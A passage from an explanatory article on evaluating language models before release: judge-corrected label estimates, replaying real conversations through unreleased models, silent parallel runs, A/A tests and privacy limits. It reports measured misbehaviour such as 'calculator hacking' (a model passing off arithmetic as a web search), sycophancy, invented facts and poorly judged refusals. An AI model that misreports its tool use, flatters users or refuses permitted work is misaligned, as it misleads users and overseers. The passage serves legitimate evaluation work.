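The 200 labels alone would give 73%. The judge passed 81% of those answers and 82% of all 10,000, so the sample was slightly harder than usual. How much precision the other 9,800 answers add depends on how often the judge and the users agree on individual answers. The table gives the standard error for two levels of disagreement.

| Answers on which judge and users disagree | User labels alone | Judge corrected by user labels |
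|---|---|---|
| 24 of 200 | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 60 of 200 | 3.1 points | 3.9 points |

With the better judge, the 200 labels are worth as much as about 340 labels without it. With the worse judge, the correction is so noisy that the team would do better to ignore the judge. A refinement called PPI++, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic published in 2024, deals with this by adjusting how much the judge's results count:

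estimate = 73% + λ × (82% − 81%)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it uses the user labels alone. The method sets λ from the data, here at about 0.76 for the better judge and 0.18 for the worse one, which gives standard errors of 2.3 and 3.1 points.

The method works only if the 200 answers are a random sample of the 10,000. Answers that users chose to rate don't qualify, because people may be more likely to rate very good or very bad ones. Synthetic items cannot replace the 10,000 either. Suppose the judge passes 92% of answers to 10,000 synthetic questions, and the team applies the correction from its 200 real answers. The result is 92% + (73% − 81%) = 84%, which is ten points too high because the correction accounts for the judge's leniency but not for the synthetic questions being easier.

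*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. It proposes a version of the method for leaderboards that break this assumption by using the votes so far to choose which pair of models to show voters next. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to the evaluation of ranked lists.

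A team comparing two models needs a separate correction for each, since a judge may be more lenient to one. With 200 labels per model and the better judge, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so a gap of less than about 7 points is not statistically significant. Any errors in the users' labels also carry over into the corrected figure. If users approve of flattering answers, as happened with the ChatGPT update of April 2025, the correction will move the estimate towards their approval rate.

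### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

A stored conversation can serve as a test item for a model that did not exist when it took place. OpenAI's researchers published an account of evaluations built from production conversations in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues developed the method further in 2026 under the name "deployment simulation". It has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, keeping everything before each message and deleting everything after it.
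2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automatic grader check each reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of a tool, and search separately for kinds not on the list.
4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The fourth step is unusual, since few benchmarks come with a record of their errors. The team studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It compared its method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations selected because earlier models had behaved badly in them. These prompts cover nine of the 20 behaviours, so three model changes give 27 cases in which both methods could predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

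| Change in the real rate | Replayed conversations, correct direction | Challenging prompts, correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Replay was much better on large changes, but neither method did much better than guessing on small ones. The Wilson intervals for the first row, 0.67 to 0.99 and 0.29 to 0.77, overlap. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors on large changes were for extremist content, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the challenging prompts on 7 of 10. Much of replay's advantage on large changes came from detecting behaviour too rare to show up with the challenging prompts.

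### Whether the predicted rates matched

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the predicted rates across the releases, so if a behaviour actually occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The team made only one forecast without knowing the outcome, for GPT-5.4. Replay was about as accurate in that forecast as the simplest alternative, which was to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Replay was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average (p = 0.66). It was better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for only 3 of the other 9. But a developer can't choose to use replay only for the behaviours that will change that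 much, because it doesn't know before release which ones they are.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. A replay would still have detected this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, so the method was better at finding the problem than at estimating its rate in a later model.

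The timing of the forecast also matters. The team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release it improved the replay system and registered new predictions on 20 April, before looking at the real rates. The March predictions did not significantly beat either alternative. The April predictions clearly beat the challenging-prompt alternative (p = 0.006), but the team then found an error in how it had calculated the alternative. Correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047, which Williams and colleagues say should not count as confirmation.

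To find the cause of the errors, researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay system, such as tools that responded differently. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, due to changes in what users asked. This is encouraging because a company can fix its replay system more easily than it can predict what its users will ask next.

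OpenAI has kept using the method. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, estimates that about 0.056% of replies would break the company's harassment policy before other safeguards act, and warns that some of its estimates have significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Employees' tasks may differ from customers', so this is better evidence of which model misbehaves less than of how often either does so outside the company. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still listed the method in December 2026.

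Agents make replay harder because their actions change files, accounts and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A second model, shown a real and a simulated record and asked which was real, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original record, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

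A replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded or how the conversation would have continued. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve predictions of the model's misbehaviour. But a team that wants to know whether users got what they wanted would still need their reactions.

### Running the new model silently

In a silent parallel run, the live system sends each request to both models but shows the user only the old one's answer. The team stores the new model's answer and scores it later. This is more demanding than a replay, because the system must answer every request twice while under load, but it tests the model on current requests with the information the live server has. It can reveal the faults that Wolt's team guards against, such as missing features or mismatched embeddings.

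Silent runs also avoid some gaps in logs. A code-completion tool can compare the new model's silent suggestion with what the programmer writes in the next half-minute, even where the old model suggested nothing. The comparison still favours the old model, because any suggestion of its that the programmer accepts becomes the correct answer. The run also does not measure outcomes, because no one can accept or reject the new model's suggestions.

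A silent run makes it easy to measure slow responses, which are hard to measure beforehand. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents. The tests ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught faulty tool calls before they affected any customers. Tools that change something, such as an account, returned invented responses, so the tests could not cover delays, side effects or the behaviour of the company's other systems. A silent run has to block the same actions, so part of this gap remains until the agent serves real customers.

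### Checking the live test itself

An A/A test splits users at random into two groups and gives both the same version, so any significant result is a false alarm. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one test in twenty should produce one. A higher rate suggests a fault in how the company assigns users, records their behaviour or calculates significance.

A team can run many A/A tests on existing data by splitting past users at random 1,000 times and comparing the halves each time. About 50 splits should look significant at the 5% level. This check would detect the problem in the Facebook study by Aye and colleagues, where the published figures count each programmer's day as a separate observation. If each programmer contributes ten days and the results for any two of those days have a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of each group's average is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what the calculation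 assumes, and about 400 of the 1,000 splits would look significant. Counting each programmer once would fix this.

The spread of the A/A differences also shows how small a gain the live test can detect. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5%, the real gain must be about 2.8 times that, or 1.4%, for the test to detect it four times out of five. If the offline results suggest a smaller gain, an A/B test of the same size will probably miss it, and a disagreement between the two is weak evidence about the benchmark. In that case the team can run the test for longer, or reduce the noise with interleaving or the off-policy estimates that work within a live test. An A/A test can't show whether the metric is worth improving. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings, for example, could have passed one and still favoured the sycophantic model.

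### Privacy limits

Most of these steps require records of what users typed, and privacy rules limit which records a team may use. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations whose users allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations by employees and business customers, requests through the API and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Errors may differ in the excluded conversations, such as those where someone uploads contracts at work, but the size of the difference can't be estimated from this study.

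Removing personal details can change the results. OpenAI reported an apparent rise in invented facts for GPT-5.5, but suspects that its process for removing identifying information caused some false alarms. If a name no longer matches the rest of the conversation, a grader may think the model made it up. A team can check for this by having authorised staff grade a small sample before and after the details are removed.

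The steps that take less work also need less user data. Reweighting requires only counts of each kind of request, which a program can produce without anyone reading the text. A silent run can score the new model's answer when the request arrives, then delete the text and keep only the numbers, but later models then can't be tested on the same requests. JetBrains accepted a similar limit when it logged features of the suggestions instead of users' code.

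Outsiders usually have no logs, but public conversations can partly replace them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the replay with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to chatbots. For 95% of the predictions, the error was less than a factor of about 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data, and WildChat picked the model with the lower real rate 64% of the time. With WildChat, errors were about 37 times as large for behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks as for other kinds of behaviour. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, so the sample contains few such tasks.

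Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat, which uses real messages, with Petri, Anthropic's program for testing models in synthetic conversations. For 11 models from several companies, the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order, a τ of 0.93. The agreement is strong, but neither ranking had been checked against real use at all the companies. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals, rather than the rare, serious ones that Petri targets.

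Sampling ordinary conversations is a poor way to find very rare behaviour. If a fault occurs in 1 reply out of 100,000, a sample of 100,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. OpenAI puts the limit of its replays at about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer faults, a team still needs synthetic or specially selected items that make the fault more likely, but the share of those items that fail doesn't show how often the fault occurs in real use.
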